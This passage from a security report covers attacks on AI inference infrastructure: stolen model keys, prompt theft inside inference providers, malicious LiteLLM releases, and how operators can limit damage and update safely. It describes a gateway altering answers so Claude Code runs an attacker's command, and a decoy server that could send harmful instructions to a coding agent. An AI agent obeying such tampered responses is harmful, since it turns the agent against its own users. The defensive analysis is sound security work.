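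KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reproduces an investigation of a smaller case by the security company Darktrace. On June 12, 2026, a cloud machine named LiteLLM-Proxy downloaded a miner and began contacting a mining service. The machine accepted remote logins from the whole internet, and someone had been guessing passwords. The page's introduction states that the attacker got in this way, but Darktrace could not confirm that any guess succeeded. Darktrace also found no evidence of a LiteLLM flaw.

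The attackers may instead have entered through the victim's gateway, since Wiz's honeypot study lists the same download server among those used to install miners through LiteLLM's tool test. If so, closing remote logins alone might not have prevented the attack. One day later, a different account in the same Amazon environment tried and failed to use hosted models. Darktrace could not link those attempts to the miner.

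### The trade in stolen model access

An attacker with a stolen provider key can run models at the key owner's expense, a crime known as LLMjacking. Sysdig introduced the term in May 2024 after it found attackers using stolen cloud credentials to reach commercial models. It estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day in the worst case, where the attacker used the victim's whole quota for Anthropic's Claude 2 models in several regions.

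Losses can be just as large at newer prices. Suppose a provider lets a customer generate 1 million output tokens a minute, at the earlier example price of $25 per million. A thief who uses the full quota costs the customer $1,500 an hour, or $36,000 a day. The loss depends mainly on the quota and on how long the theft goes unnoticed.

Free accounts are a weak substitute for a stolen key. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists their limits, including 50 requests a day at OpenRouter and 20 at SambaNova. Someone who wanted 5,000 requests a day would need 100 free OpenRouter accounts. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, says that high prices for computing power make stolen access easy to sell at a profit, and that confusing billing and unlimited scaling by default let losses grow quickly.

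By early 2026, criminals had organized this trade. Cohen and Fogel (2026) report that a honeypot run by the security company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days from December 2025. They attribute some of these to a resale business they named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Techzine describes three linked groups behind it. According to The Hacker News, the operation searched for open Ollama and vLLM servers and other unprotected interfaces, checked the quality of their answers, and sold access at a discount. The 35,000 sessions came from several attackers, including a separate campaign against MCP servers, so they don't measure the size of the resale business.

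An open vLLM server produces no bill per token, but strangers' requests slow its owner's users and can make an autoscaler rent more machines.

People who use cheap or free model access also take a risk. Security Arsenal describes a decoy model server that appeared in directories of free services soon after scanners found it. It then received a real session from someone's programming agent, including the conversation, file listings and the tools the agent could run. The decoy's operator did nothing with them, but a criminal running such a server could have read the material or sent harmful instructions back to the agent.

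### Theft inside inference providers

Customers who pay a legitimate gateway can also have their prompts read by others. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to popular AI services. Each contained a web link and Amazon credentials that appeared nowhere else. The credentials belonged to an empty account, so any attempt to use them showed that someone had read the prompt that contained them (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026).

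The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had access to the systems of three inference providers, the companies that run the models, in one case since mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attacker stole all of the couple of hundred keys that Dragos had sent in short periods in late October, each in one request to one provider. Some of the keys were in requests that the provider had refused before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems.

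The attackers tested some of the stolen keys within hours, searched the account for stored files and secrets, and tried to create new keys for Amazon's hosted models. Customers' prompts passed through the same systems, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied these prompts.

Some of the stolen prompts carried a setting called zero data retention, under which a provider should not store a prompt after answering it. The setting cannot stop an attacker who copies the prompt on arrival. Dragos also found that some companies appeared to ignore it. One unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the secret links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. An automated system may have followed the links while processing the prompts, but someone posted one link in a workplace chat 24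 days after Dragos sent it, which suggests the lab had kept the text.

Sellers on one marketplace for model access collected other prompts without breaking in, by offering the lowest prices and turning on logging. One seller took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand.

OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. The research found no breach of OpenRouter. By December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three, so customers can't assume they are the three providers in which Dragos found attackers.

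These results are unusually strong evidence of theft, because each planted key existed in only one place. They don't show what share of providers have intruders. An attacker who read the prompts but ignored the keys and links would have escaped notice.

### Altered answers

An intruder who controls a gateway can change the responses its users receive. Obsidian Security demonstrated this by altering a gateway to make Claude Code run a command the researchers chose. The gateway also removed traces of the false response from the agent's next request, so the model provider never received them.

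The researchers demonstrated this on their own systems. None of the investigations above reports altered answers. This is only weak evidence that attackers don't alter answers, because a changed answer can look like an ordinary model error and most gateways keep no trustworthy copy of the original.

Companies between the user and the model sometimes change requests. Dragos found one seller that added about 1,000 tokens to every prompt without its customers' knowledge, though the addition may have been harmless. Obsidian warns that a cheap reseller has the same control over answers as an attacker who has taken over a gateway.

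If model providers signed their answers, an agent could detect any change. But gateways such as LiteLLM normally rewrite answers into a common format, which would break a simple signature. For now, the better protection is on the developer's machine. The agent can run in a container without access to valuable files or passwords, and it can ask a person before running a risky command. This approval step is reliable only if the gateway does not supply the description of the command that the person sees.

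### Limiting what a thief can take

Microsoft recommends that operators give each team a virtual key with a spending limit and never share the master key. This reduces the damage if someone steals a virtual key.

The gateway's budgets don't limit the use of a stolen provider key, because the thief can send requests straight to the provider. The provider account needs its own limit. With a cap of $500 a day, the theft in the earlier example would stop after 20 minutes. The limit must block further requests, because an alert may go unread overnight. A cap also stops the owner's requests once the thief has used it up, so important applications should have separate provider accounts or projects, each with its own cap.

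The gateway's environment variables aren't a safe enough place for secrets, since the attacker in Microsoft's case read them in one step. Microsoft recommends a managed secret store, a separate service that releases secrets only to approved programs. An attacker who controls the gateway can still request any secret the gateway is allowed to have. But the store records each request, lets the operator cut off access in one place, and can refuse to release secrets the gateway doesn't need.

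A stronger design keeps provider keys out of the gateway. A small separate program can add the key to each outgoing request and send the request only to that provider's address. An attacker in the gateway could then run up charges during the break-in but could not steal the key. The extra program must itself be maintained and protected, but it has far fewer features than LiteLLM and so fewer places for mistakes.

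The gateway's database account should have access only to the tables LiteLLM needs. Microsoft also recommends putting the database on a private network. This would stop someone outside the network from using a stolen database password, but it would not stop the attack Microsoft observed, in which the attacker connected from the gateway.

The machine's cloud identity also needs narrow permissions. The second version of Amazon's metadata service doesn't help against someone with administrator access to LiteLLM, because Wiz demonstrated that the gateway can forward the headers this version requires. The Hacker News found no report of anyone doing this to a real deployment. A gateway that uses Amazon's hosted models may need permission to run only a few named models.

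Limits on outgoing connections would have interfered with almost every attack in this section. A gateway usually needs to reach only a handful of model providers, its database and its logging service, so the operator can block everything else. The miners could not have downloaded their software or contacted their mining services, and the key thieves would have needed another way to get their data out. The operator also has to filter domain lookups, because an attacker can hide small amounts of data in the names being looked up. Gateways whose users choose their own providers or tool servers are harder to restrict, but their operators can send that traffic through a separate proxy that permits only reviewed destinations.

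### Signs of an intrusion

Programs started by the gateway are among the earliest signs of an attack. LiteLLM seldom has a reason to open a command shell or download a file, and Microsoft treats either as a strong warning sign, particularly when the new program also reads secrets. LiteLLM does legitimately start local tool servers as separate programs, so operators who run them need to list them first.

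Network records can show activity that is missing from the gateway's own logs. In Darktrace's case, the miner used an encrypted web connection that looked ordinary, but the machine had never contacted that destination before and then connected to it repeatedly. Connections to bare IP addresses, or to services that attackers use to confirm that a command ran, are also worth an alert. Signs of an attack on the machine itself include new login keys, changed scheduled tasks and programs running from temporary folders.

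A thief who takes a provider key and uses it elsewhere leaves no further traces on the gateway, but the operator can look for this by comparing the provider's bill with the gateway's token count. If the provider charges for 50 million tokens and the gateway recorded 30 million, someone may be using the key directly. Requests for a list of available models, or for models that the organization doesn't use, are another warning sign.

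Operators can also copy Dragos's method and place a decoy cloud key among the gateway's secrets. No legitimate program uses the key, so a single attempt to use it is good evidence of a break-in. An attacker who recognizes the decoy can avoid it, but the attackers in the Dragos study tried the planted keys in bulk.

After finding an intruder, the operator should disconnect the gateway and build a new one from clean files before entering new provider keys. In the RAGFlow case, the altered application copied every key that a user entered, so an administrator who replaced the keys before rebuilding would have given the attacker the new ones. The operator should revoke the old keys immediately, even though this interrupts the service. eSecurity Planet advises reviewing every credential, tool connection and service that the gateway could reach.

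## Updating in time without installing a malicious release

The intruder in Microsoft's LiteLLM case probably used flaws that the developers had fixed months earlier, so updating promptly would probably have prevented the intrusion. But an update also puts new code on a machine that holds provider keys. Twice in 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, and users who updated fastest were among those most at risk.

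### How soon attacks follow an advisory

The SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM's key check shows how little time operators may have. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, gives the security company Sysdig's timeline:

| April 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 20, 21:14 | LiteLLM publishes the advisory on its own GitHub page |
| Friday 24, 16:17 | GitHub adds it to its global database, which feeds automatic alerts |
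| Sunday 26, 04:24 | Sysdig records the first attack |
| Sunday 26, 05:06 | The attacker returns from a second address and also tries the key-management endpoints |

Sysdig's figure of 36 hours counts from Friday, but anyone who followed LiteLLM's own page had more than five days to respond. A team that received the alert on Friday evening and dealt with it on Monday would have been too late.

The attacker directly targeted the tables that hold virtual keys, provider keys and the gateway's settings, and knew how LiteLLM spells their names. Clark saw nobody use a stolen key afterwards, so this is evidence that the attack came quickly, but not that it succeeded in stealing keys. It was the first attack Sysdig saw, and there may have been earlier ones elsewhere. The LMDeploy honeypot described earlier received its first attack about 12 hours after the same kind of database entry appeared.

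CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used is a poor source of early warning, because a flaw enters it only after someone has confirmed an attack. CVE-2026-42208 was not in the catalog when Clark published on April 27. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported on September 4 that CISA had added flaws in LiteLLM, Starlette and Kestra, all of which appear in the intrusions Microsoft had described in August.

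Other catalogs can list exploited flaws sooner than CISA's. On November 26, the security company VulnCheck listed two more LiteLLM flaws as exploited, according to *3 flaws exploited* (Torres, 2026). CISA's catalog still lacked both in early December. One, CVE-2026-136535, lets a logged-in user run commands through the settings of a tool server. Operators should install fixes before CISA lists the flaws, and treat a listing as a reason to look for intruders.

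### March 2026: a poisoned security scanner

A release pipeline automatically tests a project's code, builds packages from it and publishes them. LiteLLM's pipeline included Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws.

On March 19, 2026, a group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's add-on for GitHub. A tag is a label that its owner can move to different code, so projects that selected a version by its tag could also receive the malicious one. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, LiteLLM's pipeline installed the newest Trivy release on every run and didn't check the file against a known hash.

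Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, add two causes. All stages of the pipeline shared one environment, and the permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM were stored there as environment variables, which the malicious scanner could read.

The attackers then bypassed the pipeline and uploaded their own packages to PyPI, the public index from which Python users install software. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and 1.82.8 soon after. Both stole passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even for programs that don't use LiteLLM.

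PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes, partly because the attackers made a mistake. Without it, the versions might have stayed available for days. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes a user whose computer froze after they installed the package. The malicious file kept starting new Python processes, each of which ran the file again, until the machine ran out of memory. The user investigated and published the findings.

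LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that anyone who installed the package that day without specifying a version could have received a malicious one. This included people who installed LiteLLM only because another program depends on it. Users who had pinned an earlier version were not affected. Neither were users of the official Docker image, because its build installs exact versions from a fixed list and didn't use the PyPI packages.

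### October 2026: a malicious release from LiteLLM's own pipeline

LiteLLM paused its releases for a week and rebuilt the pipeline. It separated the stages, replaced permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones, and began signing its Docker images. It published v1.83.0, the first release from the new pipeline, on March 30.

On October 21, that system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack back to May:

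1. On May 27, a configuration file in one of LiteLLM's public repositories exposed the master key to an internal platform for programming agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked this one.
2. On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub access token. It belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization, so it gave the attacker control of every repository.
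3. The attacker ran build jobs that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker proposed a change that would make the release system take its code from a malicious repository. The approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions.
5. On October 21, the attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

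The root cause was a key that LiteLLM knew it had exposed but left active for more than four months. The damage then spread because the agent platform's token had far broader permissions than it needed. A service account limited to a few repositories would have been enough to propose code changes.

The March reforms kept a compromised build tool away from the publishing credentials, but the October attacker didn't need to steal them. An organization owner could change the pipeline's instructions and let it publish as usual. The token also came from GitHub's command-line tool, and GitHub doesn't require a second login for sensitive changes made with such a token.

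That week, a release didn't need its usual approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The team had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The device might not have stopped the attack, since Jensen and Wang acknowledge that an owner could have removed the rule anyway. It would be safer to require the last approval in a system that GitHub owners can't change. An alert whenever someone turns off the approval rules would also help, because the October attacker had to turn them off before publishing anything.

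Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the malicious code left a backdoor and again ran every time Python started. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) adds that the code took provider keys from the gateway's database and requested cloud credentials from the metadata service.

This time the official Docker images were malicious too. They stayed available longer than the PyPI package because LiteLLM first had to wake the people with access to the image registry. The times for October come from *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean account of the incident.

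| | March 24 | October 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Route to users | Direct upload with stolen credentials | LiteLLM's own pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Official Docker images | Not affected | Malicious for up to 2 hours 34 minutes |
| Signed by the project | No | Yes |

The image tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` pointed to the malicious version. An operator who followed one of these tags could have installed it without deciding to update, because Kubernetes may download the image again whenever it starts a new copy, such as when an autoscaler responds to higher traffic. Operators who had pinned an earlier image by its digest, a hash of its contents, would have kept getting that image.

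### What the signature proved

A signed release, like a signed model file, can be genuine and still harmful. Dholakia and Jaff introduced signing so that users could detect a release published with stolen credentials or altered after publication. Because the attackers in March never used the pipeline, signing would have helped against an attack like theirs if users had checked the signatures.

In October, a signature check would have passed and given false reassurance. The image did come from LiteLLM's pipeline, but the signature didn't show which source code had gone into the pipeline or whether anyone at LiteLLM had reviewed it.

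Build provenance, a signed record of the source code and build process behind a release, can help users check where a release came from. LiteLLM announced plans for it after the March attack. Users who checked such a record might have noticed that the code in 1.107.0 didn't come from LiteLLM's normal repository. But an attacker with an owner's token could have put the malicious code in that repository, and the record would then have looked right.

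LiteLLM replaced its signing key after the October attack. In November it switched to keyless signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity and receives a short-lived certificate, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Keyless signing wouldn't have prevented the October release, because the real pipeline signed it.

Signatures are still worth checking because they expose the simpler attack. To catch the harder one, an operator has to rely on someone noticing the malicious code, which takes time.

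### Should some users get fixes first?

On October 6, LiteLLM completed a fix for another critical flaw, which could let an anonymous caller become an administrator on gateways with an enterprise license. It didn't publish the fix until October 27. In the meantime, it offered enterprise customers patched versions through a private registry, a download server that requires credentials.

Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that publishing a fix now amounts to publishing the flaw, because anyone can give an AI model the differences between two versions and ask which vulnerability the newer one repairs. They therefore assume that attacks start after a release rather than after an advisory, and want customers to have time to update before attackers see the code.

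The argument is plausible, because an attacker can see from the changed lines where to look, and STAR Labs had already used Claude to find flaws in LiteLLM without that help. But Jensen and colleagues give no example of an attack that started from a patch before its advisory appeared. The fix for CVE-2026-42208 was public before its advisory, yet Sysdig recorded no attack until five days after LiteLLM's announcement. AI models have improved since April, so that case may be a poor guide to the next one.

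Private fixes leave everyone who doesn't receive them vulnerable without knowing it, and attackers can still find the flaw independently. The pilot avoided this problem because the flaw affected only enterprise customers, but later embargoes won't always avoid it. LiteLLM has since opened a permanent registry and plans to use it first for the most severe fixes from the Trail of Bits review. Jensen and colleagues say they are considering how to support open-source users.

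Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Each customer who receives a patched version can compare it with the public one, and an attacker could become a customer or break into one. During the pilot, the attacker behind version 1.107.0 controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories from October 10, four days after the embargo began, and could probably have read the fix. Jensen and colleagues call the pilot a success because customers could update before attackers had the information they needed, but after that break-in nobody can be sure this was true.

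The pilot was a lot of work for LiteLLM's staff, who had to build, test and publish every release twice. For three weeks, this and an unusual number of backports (fixes copied into older versions) took up most of the release engineers' time. The embargo lasted a week longer than planned because the company struggled to make sure every customer knew about the fix and had installed it. LiteLLM also relaxed its approval rule for releases in the same period. Jensen and Wang attribute that to the more frequent releases, not to the private registry, but a team under this much pressure is more likely to skip checks.

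Enterprise customers who used the private release avoided the malicious 1.107.0 because their release had a separate publishing route. Keeping fixes secret did not contribute to that protection. Fewer outsiders examine a private release, so malicious code in it might go undetected for longer.

A short embargo is defensible if it has a fixed end date and any operator can join, whether or not they pay. The project should also announce the date of an urgent update in advance. The OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, does this for serious flaws without revealing the details, so everyone can have staff ready.

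Operators also shouldn't wait for a CVE number. OffSeq dates the record for CVE-2026-145672, the file-reading flaw with a score of 10.0, to December 6, but LiteLLM had released the fixed versions 40 days earlier, on October 27. The same four versions ended the embargo, though the two advisories describe different effects and may concern separate flaws. A team whose scanner looks only for CVEs would have left its gateway vulnerable for those 40 days.

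### When the maintainers don't answer

SGLang's users had the opposite problem, because they learned about flaws that had no fix. CERT/CC published several notes on SGLang in 2026 after the project's maintainers failed to respond. CERT/CC's usual policy is to publish 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch.

Publishing in this situation shows attackers where to look while every server is still vulnerable. But keeping quiet would have protected users only until someone else found the flaws, and the maintainers had not replied, so there was no date to wait for. With the notes, operators at least knew which features to turn off and which ports to close, whereas people outside LiteLLM's embargo had nothing to act on.

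Publishing a flaw before a fix exists is also easier to justify for a worker socket than for a gateway. Most of SGLang's flaws were in ports and endpoints that ordinary users don't need, so an operator could block them and keep the service running. A flaw in a gateway's login check is harder to block because every user has to pass through it. A long silence from the maintainers eventually justifies publishing without a fix in both cases.

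### An update procedure for the reference deployment

The operator of the reference deployment needs separate tracks for urgent fixes and routine releases, because a single waiting period would be too long for the fixes or too short for the routine releases.

| | Urgent fix | Routine release |
|---|---|---|
| When to use it | An outsider or ordinary user could exploit the flaw, and the operator can't block the route | All other updates |
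| Wait after release | 24 hours | 7 days |
| Tests | Startup, login, permissions and a request to each model | The same, plus failures, load and cost |
| Rollout | All traffic once the tests pass | A small share of traffic for two days, then the rest |

A 24-hour wait is about nine times as long as the malicious October images stayed available. Two incidents are weak evidence for a rule, and better-hidden code could go undetected for longer than any reasonable wait, but waiting one day removes much of the risk. The wait also depends on other people installing and examining the release. If everyone waited a week, researchers and automated scanners would have to do all of the checking during that time.

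The waiting period starts when the developers publish the release, not when the operator hears about the flaw. For CVE-2026-42208, the fixed version was available before the advisory. An operator who read LiteLLM's page on Tuesday, April 21, could have tested the update that day and installed it by Wednesday, four days before the first recorded attack. An operator who first heard on Friday and waited a full 24 hours would have had 12 hours left to install it before that attack. If attacks have already begun, or nobody can work that weekend, the operator should block outside access to the gateway until the update is ready. Staff on the private network can keep using the gateway.

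The urgent track should use the smallest available update. LiteLLM's October fixes came as 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5, so a gateway on 1.105.5 could move to 1.105.6 without taking on the changes in later series. Version 1.107.0 began a new series and didn't fix any announced emergency, so it would have gone to the routine track. This distinction would have mattered that month. On October 15, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) passed on advice to patch immediately. Someone who responded by turning on automatic updates could have received the malicious release six days later.

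When the wait ends, the operator checks the signature, records the image's digest and copies the image to a private registry. Staging, production and every new copy that the autoscaler starts then use that same digest. Teams that install LiteLLM with Python's package manager should also pin a hash for every dependency. However, a team that pinned version 1.107.0 ten minutes after its release would have kept installing the malware.

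The staging environment should contain nothing worth stealing. It needs an empty database, fake provider keys and a small program that imitates a model provider. It should have no cloud identity, and its network should block and log every unexpected connection. The malicious code in 1.82.8 and 1.107.0 ran as soon as Python started, so its attempts to send data out should have appeared in the logs. As with a trial run of a model, a test with no unexpected connections doesn't show that a release is safe.

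Staging also catches accidental bugs if the operator tests what happens when other services fail. LiteLLM reports that version 1.100.0 caused outages for a customer in September. A change that hid credentials in stored error records made those records double in size with each retry. The bug did serious damage only when a model provider kept failing while Redis was also unreachable, and one process grew to 61 gigabytes. A test that simulated only one of those failures would probably have passed.

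Testing with an imitation provider misses some problems that appear only with a real one. In July, for example, versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 disrupted prompt caching for Claude Code users on Amazon's hosted models. Every answer was correct, but affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. For a routine release, the operator should send perhaps 5% of traffic through a second copy of the gateway running the new version, with its own provider key and a low spending limit, and compare its cost per request with the old version's.

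The operator should keep the previous image and a database backup from just before the update, and test restoring them in staging, because a new version may change the database in ways the old one can't read. Rolling back an urgent fix reopens the flaw, so the gateway should stay closed to outsiders until a working update is available. In October, for example, the version to reinstall after the malicious release was 1.106.2, according to the Korean account, but enterprise gateways needed 1.106.5 to close the flaw under embargo, which LiteLLM didn't publish for another six days.

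Besides rolling back the malicious release, anyone who ran 1.107.0 has to rebuild the machine and replace every secret it could access, as after any other break-in.

vLLM needs the same two tracks, but a flaw in it is less urgent if it affects only ports that the network rules already close. A malicious video that passes through the gateway is urgent. The deployment has only one copy of vLLM, so the operator either accepts an outage while the new version loads or rents a second machine. At the earlier price of $7 an hour for two GPUs, running both versions for three hours costs $21, which is cheap for a tested replacement and an immediate way back.

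If the operator used SGLang instead and CERT/CC disclosed a flaw that had no fix, the operator would turn off the affected feature and rely on the network rules described earlier. If ordinary chat requests could still reach the flaw, the operator would have to limit the service to trusted users or switch it off. The operator should also set a date, perhaps 30 days away, for moving to another runtime if the maintainers still haven't replied. It could start testing vLLM as a replacement immediately.
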